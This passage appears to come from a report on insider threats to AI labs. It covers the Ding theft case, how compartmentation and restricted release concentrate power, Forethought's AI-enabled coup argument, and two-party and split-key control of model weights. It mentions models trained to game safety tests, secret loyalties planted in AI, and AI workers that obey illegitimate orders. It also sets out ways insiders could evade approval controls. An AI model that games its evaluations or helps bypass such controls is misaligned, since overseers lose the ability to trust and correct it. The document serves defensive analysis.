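Google also restricted the documents to employees whose jobs related to them, logged file transfers, ran a system meant to detect data leaving the network, and compared where employees swiped their badges with where they logged in. None of these controls required a second person to approve copying a thousand confidential files.

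On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed all the copies he held. Google discovered the earlier uploads only around 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Investigators then searched his network history and found a year of uploads, the first made 19 months earlier.

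The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement. Google had relied on his word. The missing check was a search of its own logs after the first alert, which could have shown that his statement was false.

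Google's investigators also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Nobody has shown that the colleague knew about the theft. Badge records are reliable only if employees refuse to scan each other's badges.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyers told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions, according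 to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government dated from late 2023, months after the main uploads. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that even this evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

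Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

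Vetting Ding for foreign ties on the day of his first upload might have found nothing. He began copying three weeks before the first known emails about a job at a Chinese company, and well before he founded his own.

### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan phrase their lessons as assumptions that managers should not make. They drew those lessons partly from the Gandhi, Hanssen and Ivins cases, so we would expect the lessons to fit those cases. The Snowden and Ding cases are a fairer test because Bunn and Sagan did not use them.

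| Lesson, in short | Gandhi, Hanssen and Ivins | Snowden and Ding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It can happen in your organisation | Fits Gandhi and Hanssen | Fits both |
| 2. Background checks do not solve the problem | Fits all three, if Ivins was guilty | Fits Snowden, who had a security clearance |
| 3. People misread red flags | Fits Hanssen, whose spying often raised alarms | Fits Ding, whose first alert ended in a signed promise |
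| 4. Insiders conspire | Fits Gandhi only | Ding had a colleague's help with his badge, perhaps an innocent one |
| 5. No single measure is enough | Fits Gandhi, whose second guard was no protection | Fits Ding, but several measures together also failed |
| 6. Culture and disgruntlement matter | Hardly tested | Culture fits the badge favour; disgruntlement is hardly tested |
| 7. Insiders know the defences | Fits Hanssen best of all | Fits Ding's use of Notes and PDF files |
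| 8. People do not always follow security rules | Hardly tested | Fits Ding's badge and the NSA's unlocked racks |
| 9. Harm does not require malice | Fits Ivins, if he was guilty and meant no deaths | Fits Snowden by his own account, as he said he acted for the public |
| 10. Prepare to limit the damage as well as prevent it | Hardly tested | Fits Ding, whose laptop Google locked long after the files had left |

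Compartmentation protects secrets, but it can also leave several people each holding one piece of a warning about an insider. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years, and an FBI-led task force in San Diego had obtained emails between him and a known extremist. The San Diego office and its counterpart in Washington each believed the other was monitoring the emails, and neither was. The army kept detailed personnel files at each local base and destroyed them when an officer moved on. A lab that separates its teams needs someone who can combine reports about the same person.

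Specialists discount conspiracies more than any other threat. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider a highly credible threat, but none gave a group that rating. Yet about one in ten crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite involved several insiders. Outsiders can also force insiders to take part. The vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only when two managers acted together. In 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. The two-person control could fail without either manager being disloyal, so no background check would have helped.

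The evidence on disgruntlement comes from outside the five cases. A study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure found that 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Before 97 per cent of the attacks, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour. Fair treatment and a working complaints process are cheap, so they are worth having even if they would have made no difference to Hanssen.

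Adding controls does not always help. One security expert estimates that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, and employees who meet senseless rules get used to ignoring the rest. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off, so every insider knew which day to choose for a theft. A lab whose approval system blocks routine work several times a day should expect its engineers to develop similar workarounds, which a malicious insider could exploit.

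Preparing to limit the damage is the lesson that applies least well to stolen weights. Bunn and Sagan consider it less effective for nuclear theft too, because material that has left a site could be anywhere. It is more useful against tampering with training, if a lab keeps clean earlier versions of a model to restore.

### What a handful of cases cannot show

This section includes only cases that were discovered. Hanssen went undetected for two decades, and Google searched Ding's history only after hearing about a conference in Beijing. Bunn and Sagan think secrecy has probably hidden some serious nuclear cases even from them. A thief who was more careful than Ding and had no start-up to advertise might never be discovered.

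The cases therefore don't show how common insider theft is. Suppose a lab knows of two thefts in ten years. There were probably about two if it detects nine thefts in ten, but about 20 if it detects one in ten, and its records would look the same in both situations. The cases also leave out how many people had similar access and did nothing wrong, and without that number nobody can work out how likely any one employee is to steal. AI labs have little history of their own to draw on beyond a few public incidents, such as unauthorised changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok and contractor access at Anthropic in 2026.

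The sabotage study has a related weakness, because it looked only at saboteurs. If a lab had 5,000 employees, one of them a saboteur, and colleagues worried at some point about 4 per cent of the honest staff, a list of everyone who caused concern would almost certainly include the saboteur, but also about 200 honest people. The list would justify a closer look at the people on it, but it would be a poor basis for accusing any of them.

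According to the guide, insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This does not by itself show that fences and guards make insiders more dangerous, because the insiders' share of thefts also rises when those measures stop more outsiders, as with the cockpit door.

### Whether the outer defence helped the insider

A better test is whether each insider would have found the act harder if the defence against outsiders had been weaker or absent. In two of the five cases, the insider clearly would have. Hanssen would have had no investigations to follow without a counterintelligence unit. Gandhi's two killers were armed and beside her because they were her guards, and threats from outside had also led her security team to focus on outsiders.

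Ivins belongs with them only if he sent the letters and vaccine research counts as part of the defence against biological attack. If both are true, the defence gave him access to the weapon.

Snowden's access came from his job, so a weaker barrier against foreign hackers would have made his copying no easier or harder. Google's defences against outsiders, such as guards at the door and checks on devices, also made little difference to Ding. Monitoring of data leaving the network did hinder him, because it led him to disguise the files and caught one of his later uploads. Google also restricted sensitive files by job, which kept other employees from doing what he did. Stronger defences against outsiders did not cause either theft, and they probably don't cause most thefts by employees.

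The insiders who clearly benefited from a defence were people who operated it. The Germanwings co-pilot controlled the cockpit door lock, Indira Gandhi's killers were her guards, and Hanssen worked in the unit that would have searched for him. Their counterparts at an AI lab grant access to the weights, approve other people's requests, run the logs and place the decoys. Most researchers are more like Ding, whose ordinary work gave him access to everything he took.

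## Tracing who gains power from each security measure

A lab can work out in advance which insiders a security measure will strengthen by asking whom it stops, who is exempt, who administers it, and who could still notice abuse. Asking the same questions about the reinforced cockpit door would have revealed its weakness. The door stopped hijackers, but the person inside was exempt and controlled the lock, so colleagues who noticed abuse could not get in.

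### Answering the four questions

The answers should list roles and count people before and after the measure, because "authorised staff" could mean five people or 500. They should also treat copying weights, using a guardrail-free model and tampering with training separately. For example, an egress limit stops a researcher from copying the weights in an afternoon, but not from using a guardrail-free model on the lab's own computers.

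Exemptions are easy to miss because many are unwritten. An executive with no login is exempt in practice if they can order an administrator to log in for them, and so is anyone who can add their own name to the access list. Administering a measure includes granting exceptions, changing settings and deciding how long to keep records.

A person counts as able to notice abuse only if they would see it in time, recognise it and have somebody independent to tell. Records that only administrators read don't protect against abuse by those administrators. A lab can use the answers to work out the smallest coalition for each abuse, which is the fewest people who could carry it out together without anyone stopping them.

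A security measure can increase people's power without giving them any new permissions. If a lab cuts the number of people who can use a guardrail-free model from 200 to five, those five can't do anything new, but the other 195 can no longer do the same work, check it or recognise misuse of the model.

The table below applies the questions to six common measures. Its answers are inferences from how such measures usually work, so a lab should replace them with its own. A code-signing key is a secret number used to mark software as approved so that the lab's machines will run it.

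| Measure | Whom it stops | Who is exempt | Who administers it | Who could still notice abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller access list | Removed staff, and intruders who steal their accounts | People still on the list | Whoever grants access | People still on the list, and independent readers of access records |
| Compartmentation | Spies and staff outside the project | Leaders and security staff who see several compartments | Project heads and the security team | Members of the same compartment |
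| Isolated computing area | Remote hackers | People with permission to enter | System and site administrators | Others inside, and people outside if records reach them |
| Central logging | Nobody directly, though it deters people who fear discovery | Whoever can edit the logs or switch them off | The security team | Independent readers of the logs |
| Code-signing keys | Anyone trying to run unapproved software | Key holders | Whoever runs the signing system | Reviewers who compare signed software with the approved code |
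| Restricted model release | Criminals and the general public | The lab's staff and chosen partners | The lab | Chosen partners, and outside testers if the lab admits them |

Anyone who can use a code-signing key alone can sign altered training code, and every machine will accept it as genuine. Threshold cryptography reduces this danger by splitting the key so that several holders must act together. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, includes threshold cryptography among the measures for stopping insiders and organised criminals.

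Whom logging catches depends partly on whose behaviour the reviewers are checking. A page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes OpenAI as having "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" wherever its model Astra works as an agent, including in training. That commitment covers the model's behaviour, and catching an employee who directs Astra to do something improper may require different log searches and a different reviewer.

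### The argument that restrictions concentrate power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. One part of their argument concerns how a few people could end up as the only ones with access to it:

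1. AI with these skills would help its users seize power. If everyone had it, different groups could keep each other in check.
2. Labs will restrict access as models become more dangerous. The public will wait longer for the strongest models, and ordinary employees may lose full access too.
3. Leaders can escape the restrictions. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of security, productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either of them.
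4. Secrecy removes witnesses. In April 2025, when the three researchers published their argument, labs did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. A small group could therefore have much stronger AI than anyone else realised.
5. AI workers replace the people whose cooperation leaders used to need. Engineers, officials and soldiers can refuse an order or report it. AI workers trained to obey might do neither.

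If all five hold, a few leaders could have abilities that nobody else has, with nobody left to refuse or to raise the alarm.

Security measures contribute to this outcome mainly by narrowing access and hiding what a lab can do. They don't have to exempt leaders, since a lab can write rules that bind its executives. They also don't cause automation, which labs pursue to work faster and cut costs. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so even a lab with poor security could lose its human witnesses.

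But automation makes secrecy more dangerous. A secret project staffed by people needs many researchers, and any of them might reveal it. An AI worker can't resign or meet a journalist, and its operators can erase its memory. Forethought proposes training AI workers to refuse to bypass security or plant secret loyalties, and having them alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. This works only if the people who might plan a coup don't control the training.

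Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI-enabled coup well. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson put the chance of one in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". Coups have been rare in established democracies, and none has been enabled by AI.

### What compartmentation does to witnesses

OpenAI is the best-known example of a lab closing off its projects from its own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the company had been strengthening its defences since the previous year and sped up that work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January.

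Under a system known as "tenting", OpenAI gave information about a project only to people admitted to it. During work on the model o1, the restrictions covered code, data and conversations between teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) repeats one source's complaint that "you either had everything or nothing", although the source added that more people later got access to the specific things they needed. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint checks and kept some systems offline.

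These second-hand accounts describe slower work and difficulty collaborating between teams, but not any executive misusing a secret project. It's fairly safe to infer that tenting reduced the number of people who could have noticed such misuse, since employees can't report on a project they don't know about.

The RAND report on research ideas describes in more detail what happens as compartments tighten. It covers techniques and know-how, which people can pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. Their central principle is compartmentation, and they describe five levels of protection without recommending that any lab adopt a particular one.

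The worked example follows Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data at an imaginary lab. She needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, the head of the training team sends her only a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the unusual transfer triggers an alert. Level 4 requires two members of the training team to approve her request. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on that team. Two of its researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it.

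Each level in the example clearly makes things harder for a thief. But if someone on the training team slipped a harmful change into the recipe, dozens of people might spot it in a lab with no compartments. That lab would, however, have no reliable record of who had read or copied the recipe. At level 5, the records are much better, but few people outside the team could find the change. Two-person approval helps against a lone member of the team but not against a team acting together. The example doesn't include executives, so it doesn't show whether the compartments would restrict them.

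Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include measures that help people notice and report misconduct by insiders. They list whistleblower protection from level 2, and at level 4 they add independent assessments of each compartment, compulsory holidays and job rotation. The holidays and rotation give a replacement the chance to notice something odd. But level 4 also adds reviews of what staff publish, and level 5 adds travel restrictions and possibly housing on site. These restrictions make it harder for spies to recruit employees, but also for employees to warn anyone outside. A whistleblower therefore needs someone independent who is already cleared to hear the complaint.

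AI tools make it harder to track who can see what. The RAND report warns that an internal coding assistant with broad access might reveal one compartment's secrets to users in another. If a lab lets only executives use the assistant with full access, they can see information across compartments that no other employee can.

### Restricted release of Mythos and Astra

Labs have also begun to withhold whole models. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. The company limited access to its own staff and a few customers, then added the partners in Project Glasswing, which include Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JP Morgan Chase. The partners use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a similar one.

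OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would first give the model to the American government and to the members of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and that it declined to name those members. OpenAI said it would monitor their use and widen access later. By November, a newer version of Astra was publicly available.

This order of release largely follows Forethought's advice to share hacking abilities first with people who secure critical systems, have several parties monitor their use, and release more widely afterwards. It also means that a private company decides whose systems get protection first. These decisions are on record, but we can only infer that they increase the companies' power over governments and competitors, and neither case provides evidence that a lab has exploited its position. Such exploitation is harder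 to notice when a lab doesn't name its partners, because outsiders can't tell who has the model or ask why others don't.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who led the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to hiding the existence and abilities of advanced AI. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He estimated that the public typically heard about a frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected leaders to extend that delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown.

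Internal silos would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a dangerous AI that they believed was safe. If the AI did what they wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He also expects leaders to bring in the president early, partly because this would weaken whistleblowers. A president who first learns of a secret project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one already involved may regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

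Kokotajlo uses the Manhattan Project as a historical comparison. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. This is only one case, but it shows that secrecy can block oversight even when it fails against the enemy it is meant for.

He used to think openness would make competitors race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse so much power. As a compromise, he would keep the weights secret but make the model's abilities public. Labs would publish their safety arguments, let employees criticise them without prior approval, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use.

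The AI Futures Project essay admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner. A competitor could also use one of the 10,000 researcher accounts to try distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs and requires no stolen weights. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. The case for publishing test results and safety arguments is therefore stronger than the case for opening every internal model to researchers, since publication lets many more people criticize the work with less risk of copying.

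### How strong security can limit insiders

These concerns don't justify weak security, which makes a lab easier for a foreign spy to enter and for its own chief executive to misuse. Forethought itself recommends strong protection, provided that it holds even against senior executives.

Compartments can help in the same way. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that people who train a model could teach it to pass the lab's safety tests if they could read the testers' code. Keeping trainers and testers in separate compartments prevents this, so the testers can still give independent evidence about the model. A single compartment containing both teams under one leader doesn't provide that protection.

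Giving fewer people access reduces the number of potential thieves, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to notice and report abuse. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would abuse their access in a given year, and that each colleague on the list has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. For a list of *n* people, the chance that an abuse goes unreported is 0.95 to the power *n* − 1. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 identical labs over one year.

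| People with access at each lab | Abuses | Unreported abuses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the list from 50 people to 20 prevents more than half of the abuses but nearly doubles the number that nobody reports. With one person left, abuse is rare, but nobody can report it. The total number of abuses matters most when the abuse is copying weights, while the number of unreported abuses matters more for tampering and for misuse inside the lab.

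The calculation overstates how safe long lists are, since 200 people don't all watch each other. It also treats every abuse as equally harmful, although the last person left on the list is likely to be senior and could do more damage than most.

### Theft by a hostile state

The strongest reason to accept some concentration of power is that theft by a foreign state may be worse. Kokotajlo objects to secrecy, but he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Chinese theft of an American lab's weights was "quite plausible". Nobody at the lab could hold a state that stole them accountable. Davidson thinks AI could also entrench leaders of countries that are already autocratic, so weak security in one country could strengthen a dictator in another.

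Forethought compares coup risk with proliferation risk, the danger that terrorists or hostile states will get a harmful ability. Both risks depend on who can use the ability. Giving it to everyone prevents a monopoly, but some abilities are too dangerous for that. Giving it to one actor creates a very high coup risk, and Forethought strongly advises against it. Even a ban on all use can fail, because anyone who gets around the ban becomes the only user. For dangerous abilities, Forethought therefore favours several independent and trusted users who monitor each other.

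How widely an AI ability should be shared depends on what the ability is. They would limit military research to a small group supervised by several government bodies, but share the ability to do AI research with employees and auditors, so that no one can plant a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. They would usually give the public access to AI that is good at strategy.

The comparison suggests that restricting access is worth least when it reduces several independent users to one. That step removes everyone who could object but only a few opportunities for theft, whereas going from thousands of users to a few dozen removes many. Because the comparison contains no probabilities, it can't settle how much theft risk a lab should accept.

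### One Western project or several

Proposals to merge the leading Western labs into a single project involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. Merging would reduce racing between the labs, free more money for safety, and leave fewer systems to defend, probably with government help. But a single project would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it employed enough people, it could also give spies as many ways in as the separate labs did.

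The effect of a single leading project on power is clearer. Forethought points out that nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties. The project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models, and a fault in its AI could affect every government system that relied on it.

Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed single project could reduce the risk of a coup, because labs currently face so few constraints. He still prefers several regulated projects, and thinks even two would provide much of the benefit, since each could audit the other's models. The argument for merging would be much stronger if governments could protect only one lab well enough.

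### Which measures concentrate power by design

Smaller access lists, compartmentation and restricted release protect a model by leaving fewer people with access or knowledge, so they concentrate power even when run perfectly. A lab that uses them needs a separate check to compensate. For a short access list, that could be someone off the list who reads its records. Compartments need an independent reviewer with clearance for all of them, and a restricted model needs several users who don't depend on the lab.

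Code-signing keys, isolated computing areas and central logging concentrate power only when a lab administers them badly. A key that several people must use together stops outsiders just as well as a key that one person can use alone. An isolated area can send its records out through a one-way connection, and no administrator has to work there alone. Logging spreads power if independent people read the logs and nobody can secretly edit them. If executives control the logs, they can hide their own actions and find out which employees talked to outsiders.

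## Requiring several people to open access to the weights

Multi-party access control is any rule or mechanism that lets an action proceed only when two or more people approve it. With it, a lab can keep its access list short without letting anyone on the list act alone. The simplest version requires a colleague to click "approve", and the most elaborate uses a cryptographic key that exists only in pieces. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys.

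### Anthropic's two-party control

In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody would have permanent access to the critical systems. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated such a rule for its model weights. An employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy by stealing a password.
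2. The employee states a reason for needing access.
3. A second person approves the request when the employee makes it, so an old approval doesn't count.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

The security key protects against fake login pages, and the second approval protects against a thief who has taken over one employee's account. Because access expires, a stolen session is useful for less time. The stated reason is the weakest barrier, because the requester writes it, but investigators can compare it with what the requester then did. If nobody has standing access, the security team also has fewer routes to the weights to monitor, and any access without a matching request is suspicious.

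Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 described the rule as covering weights "and other sensitive resources". Anthropic also required privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. A footnote on the two-party rule was partly redacted for public safety. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a later report, says two-party approval was still one of ten listed controls on the weights. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Outsiders therefore know that the rule exists, but not how many people can approve a request, how long permission lasts or what the exceptions are. In August, the scope of the protections still excluded sophisticated insiders, the people who can request this access.

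### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose much stricter rules, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Their task force wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The March 2026 text is a preliminary, non-binding draft. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who don't necessarily endorse all of it.

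Under the draft, protected weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of computers, each in a single facility. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen there. Sensitive operations need approval from two authorised people (dual authorisation), and for any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian.

Custodians hold the highest of five clearance levels. The lab interviews them and their references, screens them again every 13 months, monitors their work intensively and restricts what they may do after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this vetting is enough for SL5, and say that labs may need the government's help. They say no one person should be able to act alone, partly because a private company can't investigate people as a government can.

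The computers stand in hardened areas called Red Zones, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone who isn't a custodian, including staff one clearance level down, needs a custodian beside them throughout, and the lab logs what they do. The SL5 draft covers commands typed from a desk as well as entry to the server room, whereas the NSA's two-person rule, as its auditors examined it, covered only entry.

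The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so an engineer can't open a terminal there and try things out. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it goes in. Researchers can experiment more freely on the wider SL5 network, where programs have no direct access to the weights.

### Which actions need approval, and for how long

Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to list the actions that need two people, with emphasis on protected models and their encryption keys. Reading, copying and exporting weights are obvious entries, but changes to the approval system are easier to forget. If one administrator can add an approver or extend a permission alone, that person can open the weights despite the two-person rule.

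Using a model without guardrails also needs its own entry, because a rule about opening the weights file won't necessarily cover people who only send the model questions.

A lab can't ask for approval every time a machine loads the weights, because the machines that serve the model to customers do so constantly. It has to approve the software those machines run, then let them load the weights unattended. An engineer who can log in with a machine's account can avoid the two-person rule, so logging in with such an account needs two people as well.

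Requiring several people to approve access does not secure copies of the weights stored elsewhere. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A lab has to find and remove those copies before an approval rule can do much to protect the weights.

Expiry works best combined with an egress limit. In the earlier example of a two-terabyte model and a cap of one megabyte per second, a thief could send out 3.6 gigabytes in an hour, or about 0.2 per cent of the file. Sending out the whole file would take about 556 one-hour permissions, each needing another person's approval.

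That calculation assumes that all access stops when the hour ends. A program the thief started just before then may keep running unless the system shuts it down too. The thief could also use one approved hour to copy the weights to a less protected machine inside the lab, then send them out slowly without requesting approval again. Anthropic tries to prevent this by blocking attempts to write weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

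Permissions that expire quickly take up more time, because people have to ask for them more often. A lab could keep permissions short for exporting the weights and allow longer ones for work that can't produce a copy.

### Choosing the approver

If any authorised colleague can approve a request, two corrupt people anywhere on the list are enough. "Corrupt" here means willing or forced to misuse their access. Suppose each person is corrupt with probability 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that a pool of *n* people contains at least two corrupt members is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

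1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This is about 60 per cent for 200 people and about 0.6 per cent for 12. The chance that two of them steal the weights is lower, because they would still have to find each other and decide to act. But a lab with 200 possible approvers can't assume that it has no pair who could defeat two-party control.

The SL5 draft falls between these two cases if only one of the two people has to be a custodian. Suppose 12 of the 200 are custodians and everyone is equally likely to be corrupt. A dangerous pair then consists of a corrupt custodian and any other corrupt person. The chance that the pool contains such a pair is about 10 per cent. Requiring two custodians lowers it to 0.6 per cent, but the 12 custodians then have to handle every request among themselves. Better vetting of custodians would lower both figures.

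The lab can also prevent requesters from choosing their own approvers. The table shows the position of one corrupt employee looking for a corrupt approver in the same pool.

| People in the pool | Chance that at least one colleague is corrupt | Chance that a randomly assigned approver is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.5% | 1% |
| 12 | 10.5% | 1% |

An employee who can choose the approver needs only one corrupt colleague in the pool of approvers. If the system assigns approvers at random, the employee also needs it to pick that colleague, so a larger pool no longer makes a single request more dangerous.

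Random assignment is weaker against a patient employee. If the employee has one accomplice among 199 colleagues, the system has about a 0.5 per cent chance of picking the accomplice for any given request, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once over 100 requests. The employee can make legitimate requests, let honest colleagues approve them, and steal only when the system picks the accomplice. A lab can make this harder by cutting the number of routine requests and by keeping the same approver when somebody withdraws a request and resubmits it.

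An approver chosen at random from another team can also confirm that a request gives a reason, but may not know enough about the work to recognise that the reason makes no sense. A lab would do better to draw at random from people who understand the task and don't report to the requester. But this leaves fewer possible approvers, and people who share a specialism are more likely to be friends, which makes the independence assumption less realistic.

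### Software approval and split keys

A lab can enforce the rule with software. The requester and the approver each log in, and an approval service issues a temporary credential that the storage system accepts. This is quick, and the lab can easily change who may approve. But the people who run the service may be able to issue a credential without any approval, and anyone who controls the storage system may be able to bypass the service.

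Cryptography can remove some of that power. The lab encrypts the weights, so the stored file is useless without the key, and divides control of the key among several people. The SL5 draft accepts either approach and calls the cryptographic one "split-knowledge".

Cutting a key in half is a poor way to divide it, because each holder knows half of it and has much less to guess. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a method that avoids this. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

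Here is a small example in which any two of three people can recover a secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The secret is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates points on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*:

| Holder | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 16 | 5 |

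Suppose Asha and Carla combine their points. The value goes from 10 at *x* = 1 to 5 at *x* = 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 when counting in remainders of 11. Dividing by the two steps gives a slope of 3. Going back one step from Asha's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Ben could do the same with either of them.

Asha can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone. A secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would give her the same share, as would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits her share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help her. Real schemes use enormous numbers in place of 11. To require three people, the person setting up the scheme uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a quorum of *k* needs a curve with *k* − 1 random coefficients.

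The scheme is vulnerable when the holders use their shares. If Asha and Carla type them into an ordinary computer, that computer rebuilds the whole key. Whoever controls the computer can copy the key and then decrypt the weights alone, as often as they like. The person who set up the scheme also knew the whole key at the start, so splitting it doesn't prevent that person from acting alone either.

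Threshold cryptography unlocks data without ever rebuilding the full key on any device. The secret in Shamir's scheme is a weighted sum of the shares. For Asha and Carla, it is 7 times Asha's share plus 5 times Carla's, or 70 + 25 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7. In suitable encryption systems, each holder's device can therefore apply its own share to the encrypted data and pass on only the result. Combining enough results unlocks the data. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the key at the start.

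Another option is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that keeps the key inside and uses it only after enough holders have identified themselves. This is simpler, but the lab has to trust the device and its manufacturer.

The weights still have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues want them decrypted only inside the AI chip, out of reach of the computer that hosts it, but note that current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the host's processor, and vendors generally don't claim that their commercial designs resist physical attack.

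When someone who holds a share of a split key leaves, the lab should issue new shares and destroy the old ones. If former holders might have kept enough shares to reconstruct the key, the lab should replace the key too. Otherwise, a few former employees could combine their shares and open any old encrypted copy of the weights.

### How large a quorum

A larger quorum makes abuse harder, but raises the risk that a lab can't assemble enough people when it needs them. Suppose access requires three of five holders, and each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.12 per cent. If each holder is available 90 per cent of the time, the same method gives a 99.1 per cent chance that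 at least three can take part.

| Quorum | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

A 3-of-5 quorum is less likely to be corrupted than a fixed pair of people, and more likely to be available. Requiring all five makes corruption extremely unlikely, but the weights would be inaccessible about two days in five.

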